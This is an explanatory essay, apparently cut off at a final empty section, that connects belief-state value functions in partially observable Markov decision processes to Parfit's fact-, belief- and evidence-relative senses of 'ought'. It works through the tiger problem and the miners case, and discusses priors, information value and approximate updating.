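# Belief-state value functions and evidence-relative expectation

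## Hidden states, belief states and three senses of "ought"

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical model of an agent that must act without seeing the full state of its surroundings. The theory developed in operations research from the 1960s on, and researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence later adopted it. Its central object is the belief state, a probability distribution over the states the world might be in, which the agent computes from its past observations and actions. The agent can then assign a value to its situation by averaging how well things would go in each possible state, weighted by that state's probability.

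Moral philosophers reached a similar average by asking what a person ought to do when she lacks some of the facts that bear on her choice. Many concluded that she should do what is best on average, given her evidence.

### States, observations and policies

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, build the model up from a simpler one, the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent always knows the state. An MDP has four parts:

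- a set of states $S$, the ways the world can be at a given moment;
- a set of actions $A$;
- a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that the world ends up in state $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$;
- a reward function $R(s,a)$, the payoff the agent can expect at once for taking action $a$ in state $s$.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action.

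A POMDP hides the state and adds a set of observations the agent can make and an observation function $O(s',a,o)$, which is the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has brought the world into state $s'$. The hidden state need not be a location. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an online shop that chooses which products to suggest. The customer's state includes the contents of the shopping cart, which the shop can see, and the customer's willingness to keep shopping, which the shop would have to infer.

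The agent's aim is a high return, meaning the sum of rewards from a given moment on. Many problems have no fixed end, so the sum usually includes a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discounted sum of rewards equals the expected undiscounted sum in a process that stops with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step. If the number of steps is fixed, $\gamma$ can be 1.

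A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In an MDP it can be a map from states to actions, but an agent that cannot see the state cannot use one. It could instead act on its latest observation alone. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. Such a robot would do the same thing in every place that looks the same, and so perform poorly. Some randomness in its choices helps a little, but it needs memory to do well, so the general definition of a policy, as Ghavamzadeh and colleagues give it, is a map from past observations to a probability distribution over actions. The agent's history, $h$, is the full record of its observations and actions so far.

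### The belief state and its update

Histories get longer with every step, which makes them awkward to plan with. The belief state $b$ replaces the history with one number for each state $s$, the probability $b(s)$ that the world is in $s$ given the history and a model of the environment.

Why keep a whole distribution, when the agent could just remember the most probable state? Because the most probable state gives no indication of how lost the agent is. A robot that is 95% sure of its position should get on with its errand, and one that is 30% sure might do better to look for a landmark, even if both have the same best guess. The distribution, on the other hand, leaves out nothing that matters. Kaelbling and colleagues describe it as a sufficient statistic: once the agent has the correct belief state, no further detail of its past would tell it more about the present state. (For the same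 reason, an agent can compute the value of its situation from the belief state alone.)

Suppose the agent holds belief $b$, takes action $a$ and observes $o$. Its new belief in each state $s'$ is

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The update is Bayes' rule applied after a prediction step. The sum gives the predicted probability of $s'$, before the agent takes account of what it has just observed. For every state $s$ the world might have been in, it multiplies the old probability $b(s)$ by the chance that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, then adds the results. Multiplying by $O(s',a,o)$ shifts probability toward states in which the observation was more likely. The denominator is the overall probability of the observation, which is the numerator added up over all $s'$. It is the same for every state, so dividing by it only makes the new probabilities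 sum to 1.

An example from the same paper shows both steps. Four squares lie in a row, and the third from the west is the goal. The agent can recognise the goal when it gets there, but the other three squares look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that moves into the wall at either end stays in place. The agent starts out equally likely to be on any of the three plain squares and tries to go east. The predicted probabilities for the four squares, from west to east, are 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. The agent then finds that it is not at the goal, which rules out the third square. Dividing the other probabilities by their sum, 0.667, gives 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. If the agent goes east again and still sees no goal, the belief becomes 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736, so it is nearly three-quarters sure that it is at the east end,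 even though it has seen only plain squares.

Some inputs to this calculation do not come from the agent's observations. The transition and observation functions are part of the model, and so is the prior, the belief from which the first update starts. Kaelbling and colleagues assume a complete and correct model, and under that assumption the belief state gives the true probabilities of the states. If the model or the prior is wrong, the formula still returns a well-formed distribution, but the agent should not trust it.

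### The two-door case

The tiger problem is the standard toy problem for POMDPs, and Kaelbling and colleagues use it to show what their policies look like. A simplified version is enough to explain most of what matters about belief and value.

A tiger is behind the left door or the right door, and it stays where it is. The agent can listen, open a door or leave. When it listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. The reward is −1 for listening, +10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and 0 for leaving. The agent may listen at most twice, the case ends when it opens a door or leaves, and there is no discounting. The original tiger problem has the same rewards and the same 85% accuracy, but the agent cannot leave and can listen as often as it likes. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side and the problem starts over.

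Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step changes nothing and only the correction is left. Write $p$ for the agent's probability that the tiger is on the left. After it hears the tiger on the left,

$$p' = \frac{0.85\,p}{0.85\,p + 0.15\,(1-p)}$$

With an even prior, $p = 0.5$, one "left" raises the probability to $0.425/0.5 = 0.85$. A second "left" raises it to $0.7225/0.745 \approx 0.970$. If the second sound comes from the right instead, the two sounds cancel and the probability returns to 0.5.

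| What the agent hears | Probability of "left" afterwards | Chance of hearing this from an even prior |
|---|---|---|
| left, left | 0.970 | 37.25% |
| one of each, in either order | 0.5 | 25.5% |
| right, right | 0.030 | 37.25% |

The cancelling is easier to see in odds. Each "left" multiplies the odds that the tiger is behind the left door by 0.85/0.15, about 5.7, and each "right" divides them by the same number, so only the difference between the two counts matters. In the original problem, with discounting and no limit on listening, the best plan from an even start is to listen until one count exceeds the other by two.

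The even prior of 0.5 is part of the example's setup, and the agent can't learn it from the sounds it hears. An agent with a different prior would have a different belief after hearing the same two sounds.

### What a person ought to do without the facts

The moral philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that words like "ought" and "wrong" have several senses, and that people who don't distinguish them will disagree needlessly. The Philosophers' Magazine quotes his definitions of "wrong". An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, supposing that the agent's beliefs about those facts were true. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, supposing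 that what the available evidence gives her decisive reason to believe about those facts were true. "Ought" has the same three senses.

In the magazine's example, a woman leaves a baby to enjoy a piece of candy that contains a deadly poison. In the fact-relative sense, she ought to have taken it away. If she had no reason to suspect anything, then in the other two senses she did what she ought to have done. But if she notices a warning on the candy and fails to draw the obvious conclusion, she acts wrongly in the evidence-relative sense, because her evidence supports taking the candy away. She still does nothing wrong relative to what she believes.

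Parfit also calls the belief-relative "ought" the rational "ought". Kiesewetter (2012), in *A Dilemma for Parfit's Conception of Normativity*, quotes Parfit's example of someone who falsely believes that he must run away to survive a poisonous snake, when only standing still will save him. This person ought rationally to run, although he has no reason to run and a decisive reason not to.

The labels in this literature can mislead. Parfit's early draft *What We Together Do* (1988) had only two categories, "objectively right" and "subjectively right". He defined the subjectively right act by what the agent has reason to believe at the time, and said that unreasonable beliefs cannot justify an act. So "subjectively right" in this draft is close to what he later called evidence-relative, and has little to do with the belief-relative sense.

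An article in The Philosophers' Magazine discusses whether a single "ought" could replace the different senses if a clause specified the relevant information, as in "What ought she to do, given only this information?" It expresses doubt that anyone can make "given only" precise. Its list of questions is still useful because it separates the evidence available from the evidence available *to her*. For example, a doctor's file may hold a test result that the doctor on duty has not had a chance to see. Philosophers also dispute which sense of "ought" is primary.

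### The miners

The case that most sharpened these distinctions goes back to Donald Regan (1980) and to Parfit's draft. Kaczmarek and Lloyd give its now familiar form in *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*. Floodwater threatens 100 miners, who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B. A rescuer can block one shaft. If she blocks the shaft with the miners in it, they all live. If she blocks the empty one, the other floods completely and they all die. If she blocks neither, both shafts partly flood and 10 miners die. On her evidence, the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft.

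| | Survivors if the miners are in A | Survivors if they are in B | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Block B | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Block neither | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Almost everyone agrees that she should block neither shaft. Yet she knows that this is not in fact the best act, because blocking one of the shafts would save 10 more miners, wherever they are. Parfit's 1988 version has ten men and a sure way to save nine, and he calls the corresponding choice "certain to be objectively wrong".

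The miners case shows that someone who lacks the facts should not simply do whatever is most likely to be right in the fact-relative sense. Blocking A and blocking B each have a 50% chance of being the best act, and blocking neither has no chance. A rescuer who followed this rule would therefore block one of the shafts and kill 100 people half the time. The rule is based only on how likely an act is to be best, and leaves out how much is lost when it isn't.

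Act consequentialism holds that the right act is the one with the best outcome. For this view, Parfit defines the subjectively right act as the one with the greatest expected goodness, which is the sum of the possible good effects minus the sum of the possible bad effects, each weighted by its probability. In his example, an act has a 1/2 chance of saving twenty lives and a 1/5 chance of causing the loss of five, so its expected goodness is 10 − 1, or 9. What the rescuer ought to do in the miners case then depends on her evidence, as it should. If her evidence made it more than 90% likely that the miners were in shaft A, blocking A would save more than 90 of them in expectation, so she ought to block it.

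The miners case is also a problem for Parfit's later definitions. Kiesewetter points out in a note that the rescuer has no false beliefs. She believes that, on her evidence, the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, and this is true. Asking what she ought to do "if her beliefs were true" therefore changes nothing about her situation, and in the fact-relative sense she ought *not* to leave both shafts open. So the test gives the wrong answer in the case that made the distinction famous. A definition stated directly in terms of probabilities avoids this problem. In the evidence-relative sense, at least where only outcomes matter, she ought to do what has the highest expected value given the probabilities her evidence supports.

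The two-door case has the same structure. If the tiger is on the left, the best act in fact is to open the right-hand door at once, for a reward of 10. An agent that listens first can get 9 at most, and one that leaves at once gets 0, so both are certain to do worse. But with an even prior, opening a door without listening is worth −45 on average, far less than the 0 from leaving. One difference is that the rescuer faces a single choice on fixed evidence, while the agent at the doors can give up some reward to gather more evidence.

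In both cases the probabilities are given. The miners are equally likely to be in either shaft by stipulation, and the tiger's prior is part of the problem. A reinforcement learning agent, which learns from the rewards its actions bring, may not be given any probabilities. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe such an agent as acting in an environment it knows only incompletely and learning from the data it gathers there. Some of these agents build a model from the data. Others learn directly how to choose actions, and may have no explicit prior or observation function to inspect.

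Do a trained agent's values depend on its own observations, on how often events occurred in its training, or on both? What follows when those frequencies differ from what the agent knows about its current environment?

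## How value is defined over belief states

The usual standard for judging a trained agent's values is an agent that has a correct model of its environment and calculates exactly. For such an agent, the value of a situation depends on the history only through the belief state. Most of the theory of POMDPs rests on this fact.

### Why the belief state is enough

An agent choosing an action cares about more than the present state. It also cares about the rewards and observations still to come, so a summary of the past has to preserve its predictions about those too. Hauskrecht (2011), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, makes the requirement exact. He starts from the complete information state, which consists of the prior and the full history of actions and observations. A shorter summary is sufficient for control if the agent can update it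 from the latest action and observation alone, and if it always yields

- the same probabilities for the present state as the complete information state;
- the same probabilities for the next observation, whichever action the agent takes.

The belief state meets the first condition by definition. It meets the second because the probability of the next observation, $\Pr(o \mid a,b)$, is the denominator of the update rule and depends only on the model, the action and $b$. The rule then computes the next belief from $b$, $a$ and $o$. So if two histories lead to the same belief, each action has the same expected reward and the same observation probabilities after both, and each observation leads to the same new belief. This holds at every later step too, so any plan is worth the same after both histories. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Amato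 and colleagues, 2014) credits the result to *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965).

In the original tiger problem, where the agent can listen as often as it likes, an agent that has heard five sounds from each side has the same belief, and so the same expected future reward, as one that has heard none. It has lost ten points by listening, but that loss doesn't affect what it can earn from then on. In the two-door case, where listening is limited, the agent also has to count its listens, because two agents with the same belief can have different expected future rewards if only one of them can still listen.

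The complete information state includes the prior, so two agents with different priors can value the same history differently without either miscalculating.

Sufficiency can also fail in models with delays in the observation and action channels, which Hauskrecht mentions. If a robot's camera images arrive three steps late, the next image depends on where the robot was, and a belief about where it is now is not enough to predict it. Teams are harder still. Bernstein and colleagues study several agents that share a reward but make different observations. Each agent is uncertain about the others' observations and beliefs as well as about the state, and it isn't clear how to define a belief state.

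### A decision process over beliefs

If the belief state is enough, the agent can treat it as the state. It always knows its own belief, so the POMDP becomes a fully observed MDP with beliefs in place of states. The actions stay the same. The expected reward of taking action $a$ in belief $b$ is the average

$$\rho(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a)$$

The transitions between beliefs come from the update rule. Once the agent has chosen $a$, only the observation can vary, so the next belief is $b_{a,o}$, the result of updating $b$ on $a$ and $o$, with probability $\Pr(o \mid a,b)$. In the two-door case, listening changes the belief but not the tiger's location. Listening from an even prior takes the probability of "left" to 0.85 or 0.15, each with probability 0.5. Listening again from 0.85 takes it to 0.970 with probability 0.745 and back to 0.5 with probability 0.255.

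Kaelbling and colleagues concede that $\rho$ looks strange, since the agent appears to collect rewards for merely believing that it is in a good state. They answer that $\rho$ is the agent's true expected reward if the model is correct. If the model is wrong, $\rho$ may differ from the true expected reward. Suppose an agent wrongly treats the sounds as infallible. After hearing one "left", it is certain that the tiger is on the left, and it values opening the right-hand door at 10. In fact the tiger is behind the right-hand door 15% of the time, so opening it is worth $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$.

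For a fixed policy $\pi$, the value function $V^\pi(b)$ is the expected return from belief $b$ on. The optimal value function $V^*$ assigns to each belief the highest expected return that any policy can reach from it. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(b) = \max_{a}\Big[\rho(b,a) + \gamma \sum_{o} \Pr(o \mid a,b)\, V^*(b_{a,o})\Big]$$

The value of an action is its expected immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the beliefs it may lead to, and the value of a belief is the value of the best action in it. The equation has no separate term for information. In the tiger problem, listening has a reward of −1 and leaves the tiger where it is, so any value it has must come from the later beliefs, some of which allow a better choice of action. Kaelbling and colleagues consider it a strength that the model does not separate acting on the world from learning about it, because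 most actions do both. For example, a robot that stops to ask for directions also loses time, and a robot that crashes into a wall also learns that it is in a dead end.

$V^*$ appears on both sides of the equation. Value iteration finds it by repeatedly putting a guess on the right-hand side, computing the left-hand side, and using the result as the next guess. With $\gamma$ below 1, the guesses converge on $V^*$. Hauskrecht gives a bound on the remaining error. If the last round changed no belief's value by more than $\epsilon$, the result is within $\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the optimum at every belief. For $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 0.19. In a problem with a fixed number of steps, the same procedure works backwards from the last step and gives the exact answer.

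### Fixed plans are linear in the belief

There are infinitely many beliefs, so a computer can't store a value for each one. The shape of the value function still makes it possible to calculate the values.

Consider a plan for a fixed number of steps. It names a first action, then a second action for each observation that might follow, and so on to the end. Kaelbling and colleagues call this a policy tree. How well a tree $p$ does depends on the state the world is in. Write $a_p$ for its first action and $p(o)$ for the part of the plan that follows observation $o$. In state $s$ the tree is worth

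$$V_p(s) = R(s,a_p) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a_p,s') \sum_o O(s',a_p,o)\, V_{p(o)}(s')$$

The agent doesn't know $s$, so from belief $b$ the tree is worth

$$V_p(b) = \sum_s b(s)\, V_p(s)$$

The value of a plan $p$ at belief $b$ is the average of its values $V_p(s)$ in each possible state, weighted by the probability $b$ assigns to that state. It is linear in $b$ because $V_p(s)$ does not depend on $b$, which only determines the weights. The plan refers only to observations, so the agent carries out the same plan whichever state it is in.

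For a given number of steps there are finitely many trees, and the agent should follow the one that does best from its belief:

$$V(b) = \max_p \sum_s b(s)\, V_p(s)$$

With only two states, each tree's value is a straight line when plotted against the probability of one of them. The optimal value follows the highest line at each point, so its graph is made of straight pieces and bends only upwards. Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, proved that the optimal value over a finite number of steps is piecewise linear and convex in the state probabilities. Convexity means that the value of a mixture of two beliefs is never higher than the same mixture of their values. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that this is to be expected because near the corners of the belief space the agent is almost sure of the state and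 can choose an action that suits it, while in the middle it can't choose as well and tends to earn less.

With an infinite horizon, the value function is still convex, but Bernstein and colleagues note that it may not be piecewise linear. Sondik's *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon* identified a class of policies whose value functions are piecewise linear. The tiger problem has an optimal policy of this kind.

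### The two-door case from an even prior

One number fixes the whole belief here, so let $b$ now stand for the probability that the tiger is on the left. When the agent has no listens left, it can leave for 0, open the right-hand door for $10b - 100(1-b)$, or open the left-hand door for $-100b + 10(1-b)$. The optimal value at this last step is

$$V_0(b) = \max\{\,0,\; 110b - 100,\; 10 - 110b\,\}$$

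The right-hand door is worth opening only if $b$ is above $100/110$, or about 0.909, and the left-hand door only if $b$ is below 0.091. In between, the agent should leave. The thresholds are strict because the penalty for opening the wrong door is ten times the reward for opening the correct one. In the original tiger problem the upper threshold is slightly lower, at 0.90, because the agent cannot leave and its alternative is to listen, for a reward of −1.

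From an even prior, hearing one "left" raises $b$ to 0.85, which isn't enough to act on. If the agent could listen only once, the sound would never change its next action, and the agent would lose a point without any benefit.

Listening becomes worthwhile if the agent can listen twice. Suppose it has heard one "left" and can listen once more. With probability 0.745 it hears "left" again, $b$ rises to 0.970, and opening the right-hand door is worth 6.678. With probability 0.255 it hears "right", $b$ returns to 0.5, and it leaves. The second listen is therefore worth $0.745 \times 6.678 - 1 = 3.975$, against 0 for leaving and −6.5 for opening a door at once. By symmetry, the value is the same after one "right". So the first listen is worth $3.975 - 1 = 2.975$, and the best plan from an even prior is to listen twice, open the door away from the sounds if they agree, and leave if they don't.

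Scoring the plan by its outcomes gives the same number. Both sounds are correct with probability 0.7225, which adds 7.225. Both are wrong with probability 0.0225, which subtracts 2.25. Listening subtracts another 2, so the total is $7.225 - 2.25 - 2 = 2.975$.

| Plan | Value if the tiger is on the left | Value if it is on the right | Value at $b = 0.5$ | Value at $b = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
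| Leave at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open the right-hand door at once | 10 | −100 | −45 | −1 |
| Listen once; open the right-hand door after "left", otherwise leave | 7.5 | −16 | −4.25 | 5.15 |
| Listen once; open the door away from the sound | −7.5 | −7.5 | −7.5 | −7.5 |
| Listen twice; open the door away from the sounds if they agree, otherwise leave | 2.975 | 2.975 | 2.975 | 2.975 |

The plan of listening twice is worth the same in both states, so its value doesn't depend on the belief and its line is flat. It is the best plan only when $b$ is between about 0.27 and 0.73. At $b = 0.9$, listening once and opening the right-hand door if the agent hears "left" is worth 5.15, which is more than listening twice. The optimal value function has three straight pieces with no listens left, five with one and nine with two.

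An agent can follow the best plan without computing any probabilities. From an even prior, it only has to remember the first sound and compare it with the second. For the original problem, Kaelbling and colleagues convert the optimal policy into a small graph that tracks the difference between the two counts of sounds. If listening is only 65% accurate, the agent needs a lead of five instead of two, so the graph must be larger. Good behaviour in a partially observable problem therefore does not by itself prove that the agent stores a distribution.

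### What information is worth

Suppose the agent gets an extra observation free of charge before it acts, and that the observation leaves the state alone. It will then hold belief $b_o$ with probability $\Pr(o)$. Averaged over the possible observations, the new beliefs equal the old one: $\sum_o \Pr(o)\, b_o = b$. Two sounds from an even prior may push the belief to 0.970, to 0.030 or back to 0.5, but the average is still 0.5. By convexity,

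$$\sum_o \Pr(o)\, V(b_o) \;\ge\; V\Big(\sum_o \Pr(o)\, b_o\Big) = V(b)$$

so free information never lowers expected value. There is also a proof without any geometry: the agent could ignore the observation and do what it would have done anyway.

The inequality allows the gain to be zero. From an even prior, one sound is worth nothing to an agent that must then decide, even without a listening penalty, because the agent leaves whatever it hears. Two sounds are worth 4.975 before the penalty, since they agree with probability 0.745 and opening a door is then worth 6.678. Subtracting 2 for the two listens gives a net gain of 2.975. An agent that judged each observation separately and rejected any worth less than its penalty would never start listening, and would miss this gain.

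These values assume that the agent's model is correct. Suppose the sounds are actually noise, equally likely to come from either side, but the model treats them as 85% accurate. Two free sounds will agree half the time. When they do, the agent opens a door with a 50% chance of finding the tiger, and the expected value of opening it is −45. Without the sounds the agent would have left, so hearing them loses it 22.5 points on average. The agent still calculates that they are worth 4.975 points.

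### Why the fully informed average is too high

In the two-door case, the true value from an even prior is 2.975. Averaging what each state is worth to an agent that can see it, weighted by the belief, overestimates this value. The average is 10 at every belief, because an agent that sees the tiger always opens the other door.

The informed average can never be too low. Write $V_{\text{full}}(s)$ for the optimal value of state $s$ to an agent that observes the state at every step. Such an agent could ignore what it sees and follow any policy tree $p$, so $V_p(s) \le V_{\text{full}}(s)$ in every state. Weighting both sides by $b(s)$ and choosing the best tree gives

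$$V(b) = \max_p \sum_s b(s)\, V_p(s) \;\le\; \sum_s b(s)\, V_{\text{full}}(s)$$

An informed agent picks the best plan for each state, while an uninformed agent must use one plan in all of them. The value of perfect information is the difference between their expected values. In the miners case, an informed rescuer saves 100 miners on average and an uninformed one can average at most 90, so the difference is 10 miners. An agent at the two doors with an even prior and two listens remaining should pay up to $10 - 2.975 = 7.025$ to learn which door hides the tiger.

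An informed average also distorts the comparison between actions. The QMDP approximation, from *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995), averages the fully informed value of each action over the current belief. This assumes that the agent will see the state from the next step on, whatever it does now. Sutton and Barto note in their lecture slides, *Partial Observability*, that such a method cannot produce policies that act to gain information, although it can work surprisingly well.

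The problem appears when the two-door case has a fourth action, waiting, which has a reward of 0, reveals nothing and doesn't use up a listen. QMDP values listening at 9 and waiting at 10, because it assumes that the agent will see the tiger after either action, and listening loses one point. An agent that uses QMDP therefore waits. Since it learns nothing, it makes the same comparison again and waits forever, for a return of 0.

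*Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (Krale, Koops et al., 2025) uses a similar example. The hidden state is $x$ or $y$ with equal probability. A correct guess earns 1, a wrong guess earns 0, and guessing ends the problem. The agent can also wait, which gives it no information and has a 20% chance of switching the state. The best policy is to guess at once, for an expected reward of 0.5. QMDP values waiting at $\gamma$. The fast informed bound, a tighter approximation, assumes that the agent sees each state one step late. The state may have switched by then, so the bound values waiting at $0.8\gamma$. The paper's first proposed improvement extends the delay to two steps, which gives $0.68\gamma^2$. For $\gamma = 0.95$, these values are 0.95, 0.76 and 0.61. Assuming that the agent has less information brings the estimate closer to the true value, but all three estimates are too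 high.

### When exact values are out of reach

The number of policy trees grows extremely fast with the number of steps. With three actions and two observations, as in the original tiger problem, there are 3 trees of one step, 27 of two steps, 2,187 of three and more than 14 million of four. Most trees are not the best choice for any belief, and only five of the 27 two-step trees are best for some belief. Hauskrecht reports that finding the useful trees is itself intractable in general. Exact planning over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, and computer scientists believe that PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. With no limit on the number of steps, finding an optimal policy is generally undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it in every case. With discounting, rewards far in the future hardly count, so a long enough finite horizon approximates the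 optimal value as closely as one likes, given enough time and memory.

Practical methods reduce computation by evaluating fewer beliefs. Starting from an even prior, an agent in the two-door case can hold only five beliefs (0.030, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 and 0.970), so it needs values only for those. *Restricted Value Iteration* (Zhang and Zhang, 2011) confines the calculation to beliefs that the agent could hold after at least one action and observation, and shows that this needn't reduce the quality of the result. Other algorithms work with a finite sample of beliefs. If such an algorithm finds the exact value of some plans but misses others, its answer is a lower bound on the optimal value, because a plan it missed may be better.

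An upper bound is harder to get because it has to hold for every possible plan. The informed averages provide one. The solvers HSVI and SARSOP start from the fast informed bound, search among beliefs that a good policy would be likely to reach, and narrow the gap between the lower and upper bounds. When Krale and colleagues started SARSOP from their tighter bounds, it closed the gap faster on a wide range of test problems, even counting the extra time needed to compute those bounds. Methods such as POMCP and DESPOT handle increasingly large problems but typically provide no upper bound, so a user may know roughly how well a medical treatment plan will do without knowing whether a much better one exists.

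## Is the expectation relative to evidence or to belief?

The formula for an expectation is the same wherever its probabilities come from. In *Does MITE Make Right?*, Hedden calculates expected moral value with probabilities that represent what the agent in fact believes, so in Parfit's terms the expectation is belief-relative. It would be evidence-relative if he used the probabilities that her evidence supports.

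Despite its name, the belief state seems to belong on the evidence-relative side. A short argument leads there:

1. The value of a belief state is the expected return given the agent's history.
2. The history and a model of the environment, prior included, fix the belief state.
3. If the model is the one that the agent's evidence supports, an expectation calculated from it is evidence-relative.

Premise 1 is safe as long as the state includes everything else that affects future rewards, such as the number of listens left. But the return adds up whatever rewards the designer chose, so an online shop's value function may measure only expected sales. The agent's value and the moral philosopher's are averaged in the same way, but they need not be averages of the same thing.

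Premise 2 is mathematically true. Bayes' rule determines the agent's new belief, provided the model gave the observation a nonzero probability. But the premise is true only because it counts the prior as part of the model, so the argument's success depends entirely on premise 3, and therefore on whether evidence can support a prior.

### Where the prior comes from

Suppose two agents in the two-door case have each used both listens and heard "left" both times. The first started with a prior of 0.5 for "left", so it now assigns "left" a probability of 0.970, and opening the right-hand door is worth 6.678. The second started with a prior of 0.2, so its probability is now 0.889. Opening the same door is worth −2.2 for this agent, so it should leave.

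Sometimes other evidence settles which prior is right. If the agent knows that a keeper places the tiger by tossing a fair coin, hardly anyone would dispute that its evidence supports 0.5. A known frequency can also settle the prior (a trained agent may get its prior from frequencies in its training). The hard case is an agent that knows only that there are two doors and one tiger.

Epistemologists disagree about whether a body of evidence always supports exactly one degree of belief in a given proposition. Defenders of uniqueness think it does, while permissivists think some bodies of evidence allow several. A common argument for uniqueness is that permissivism makes opinions arbitrary. If 0.2 and 0.5 were equally reasonable on the same evidence, an agent that held one of them would have no reason to prefer it to the other.

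Permissivists can answer that a defender of uniqueness should then be able to say what the right number is. The traditional proposal is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish. With two doors, it gives each a probability of 0.5. But suppose there is one stall behind the left door and two behind the right. Counting doors still gives 0.5 for "left", while counting stalls gives 1/3. Someone has to choose what to count, and it is hard to see how the evidence could determine that choice.

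If uniqueness is true, "the evidence-relative value" is a single number, even if nobody knows how to find it. An agent that starts from 0.2 when its evidence supports 0.5 then has a value that is only belief-relative, however carefully it updates. If permissivism is true, the evidence may support only a range of priors. If any prior from 0.3 to 0.7 is reasonable, then after two sounds from the left, opening the right-hand door is worth between 2.5 and 8.6. Every reasonable agent therefore opens it, though they disagree about how much doing so is worth. If the range included priors below about 0.24, they would also disagree about whether to open it.

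A permissivist could say that the value is relative to the evidence and a prior. This still differs from the belief-relative view, because the agent's prior and evidence together fix the value, and an agent that updates wrongly gets a wrong value by its own standard. Some subjective Bayesians even allow any prior that obeys the laws of probability. On their view, evidence governs only how opinions change, so calling the resulting value "evidence-relative" overstates the role of evidence.

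How much this matters depends on the choice. When listening is unlimited and one count leads by four, the agents that began at 0.5 and 0.2 assign probabilities of 0.999 and 0.996, so the difference in their priors hardly matters. Other choices don't require a prior. In a case from Muñoz and Spencer's *Knowledge of Objective ‘Oughts’*, an avalanche has trapped 100 climbers in one of two caves. If the rescue team tries the wrong cave first, 50 climbers freeze. If it comes without snowmobiles, 10 more die on the way down. The team's leader can only guess which cave to try, but she should send the snowmobiles because they save 10 people either way. An option that is better in every state is better on average under every prior. Opening the right-hand door is the best act in one state and the worst in the other, so whether it is better on average can depend on the prior.

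### Whose evidence

In planning, the designer supplies the agent's model. Suppose the agent at the two doors is a robot whose designer tested its microphone and found it was right 85% of the time. The robot never saw those tests, so is 0.85 part of *its* evidence?

A robot's model seems to count as part of its evidence if the designer had good grounds for it. Similarly, we count what a doctor learned in medical school as part of her evidence, even though she relies on drug trials that she did not run and may not have read about. If the designer made up the model's numbers, the robot's expectation rests only on the designer's belief.

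The designer's evidence and the robot's can also come to differ. Suppose the designer chose an even prior because the keeper said he tosses a coin. After the robot has set off, the keeper admits he puts the tiger behind the right-hand door four times out of five. The robot listens twice, hears "left" both times, and values opening the right-hand door at 6.678. The designer, whose prior for the tiger being on the left is now 0.2, would use the same sounds to value it at −2.2 and would want the robot to leave.

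In *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, Kiesewetter (2011) holds that the evidence available to a person consists of the facts she would take into account if she used her rational capacities properly. The keeper's admission is not available to the robot in this sense, because the robot could not learn of it by reasoning, however well it reasoned. The robot's own evidence supports opening the door. The answer would probably be different if the message had been in the robot's memory and a fault had kept the robot from reading it, though the line between a machine's faults and the limits of its capacities is not obvious.

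A correct model doesn't guarantee an evidence-relative value either. Exact updating often takes too much computation, so many agents approximate it. One method, the particle filter, stores a belief as a collection of guesses about the state. Suppose the robot keeps ten guesses, five for each door. After it hears "left", it draws ten new ones, each of which is "left" with probability 0.85. The chance that all ten come out "left" is $0.85^{10}$, or about 20%. When that happens, the robot treats the tiger's location as certain.

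| After one "left", with one listen remaining | On the evidence ($b = 0.85$) | On the ten guesses ($b = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Open the right-hand door | −6.5 | 10 |
| Listen again, then choose the best act | 3.975 | 9 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 |

The robot opens the door, which is the best action relative to its stored belief. But it should have listened again relative to its evidence, and by opening the door it lost more than ten points of expected reward.

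Philosophers often set aside the possibility that an agent's beliefs differ from what her evidence supports. Muñoz and Spencer discuss only agents whose beliefs are reasonable given their evidence, and Podgorski, in *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*, at first groups an agent's actual uncertainty with the uncertainty her evidence supports. This does no harm for an agent that updates exactly from a well-supported model, because its beliefs match its evidence. An agent that updates only approximately computes something closer to belief-relative value, and how close this comes to evidence-relative value depends on the quality of the approximation.

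Spelman (2017), in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief*, argues that a person's obligations depend on what she believes to be best. He accepts some hard consequences of this view, including that an agent could be morally infallible. Kiesewetter objects that a person could escape an obligation by refusing to believe an inconvenient truth for which she has overwhelming evidence. Even if Spelman is right about obligation, a belief-relative standard is of little use for judging the robot, because the robot with ten guesses would pass despite making the kind of mistake a designer wants to find.

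### When the evidence supports only probabilities

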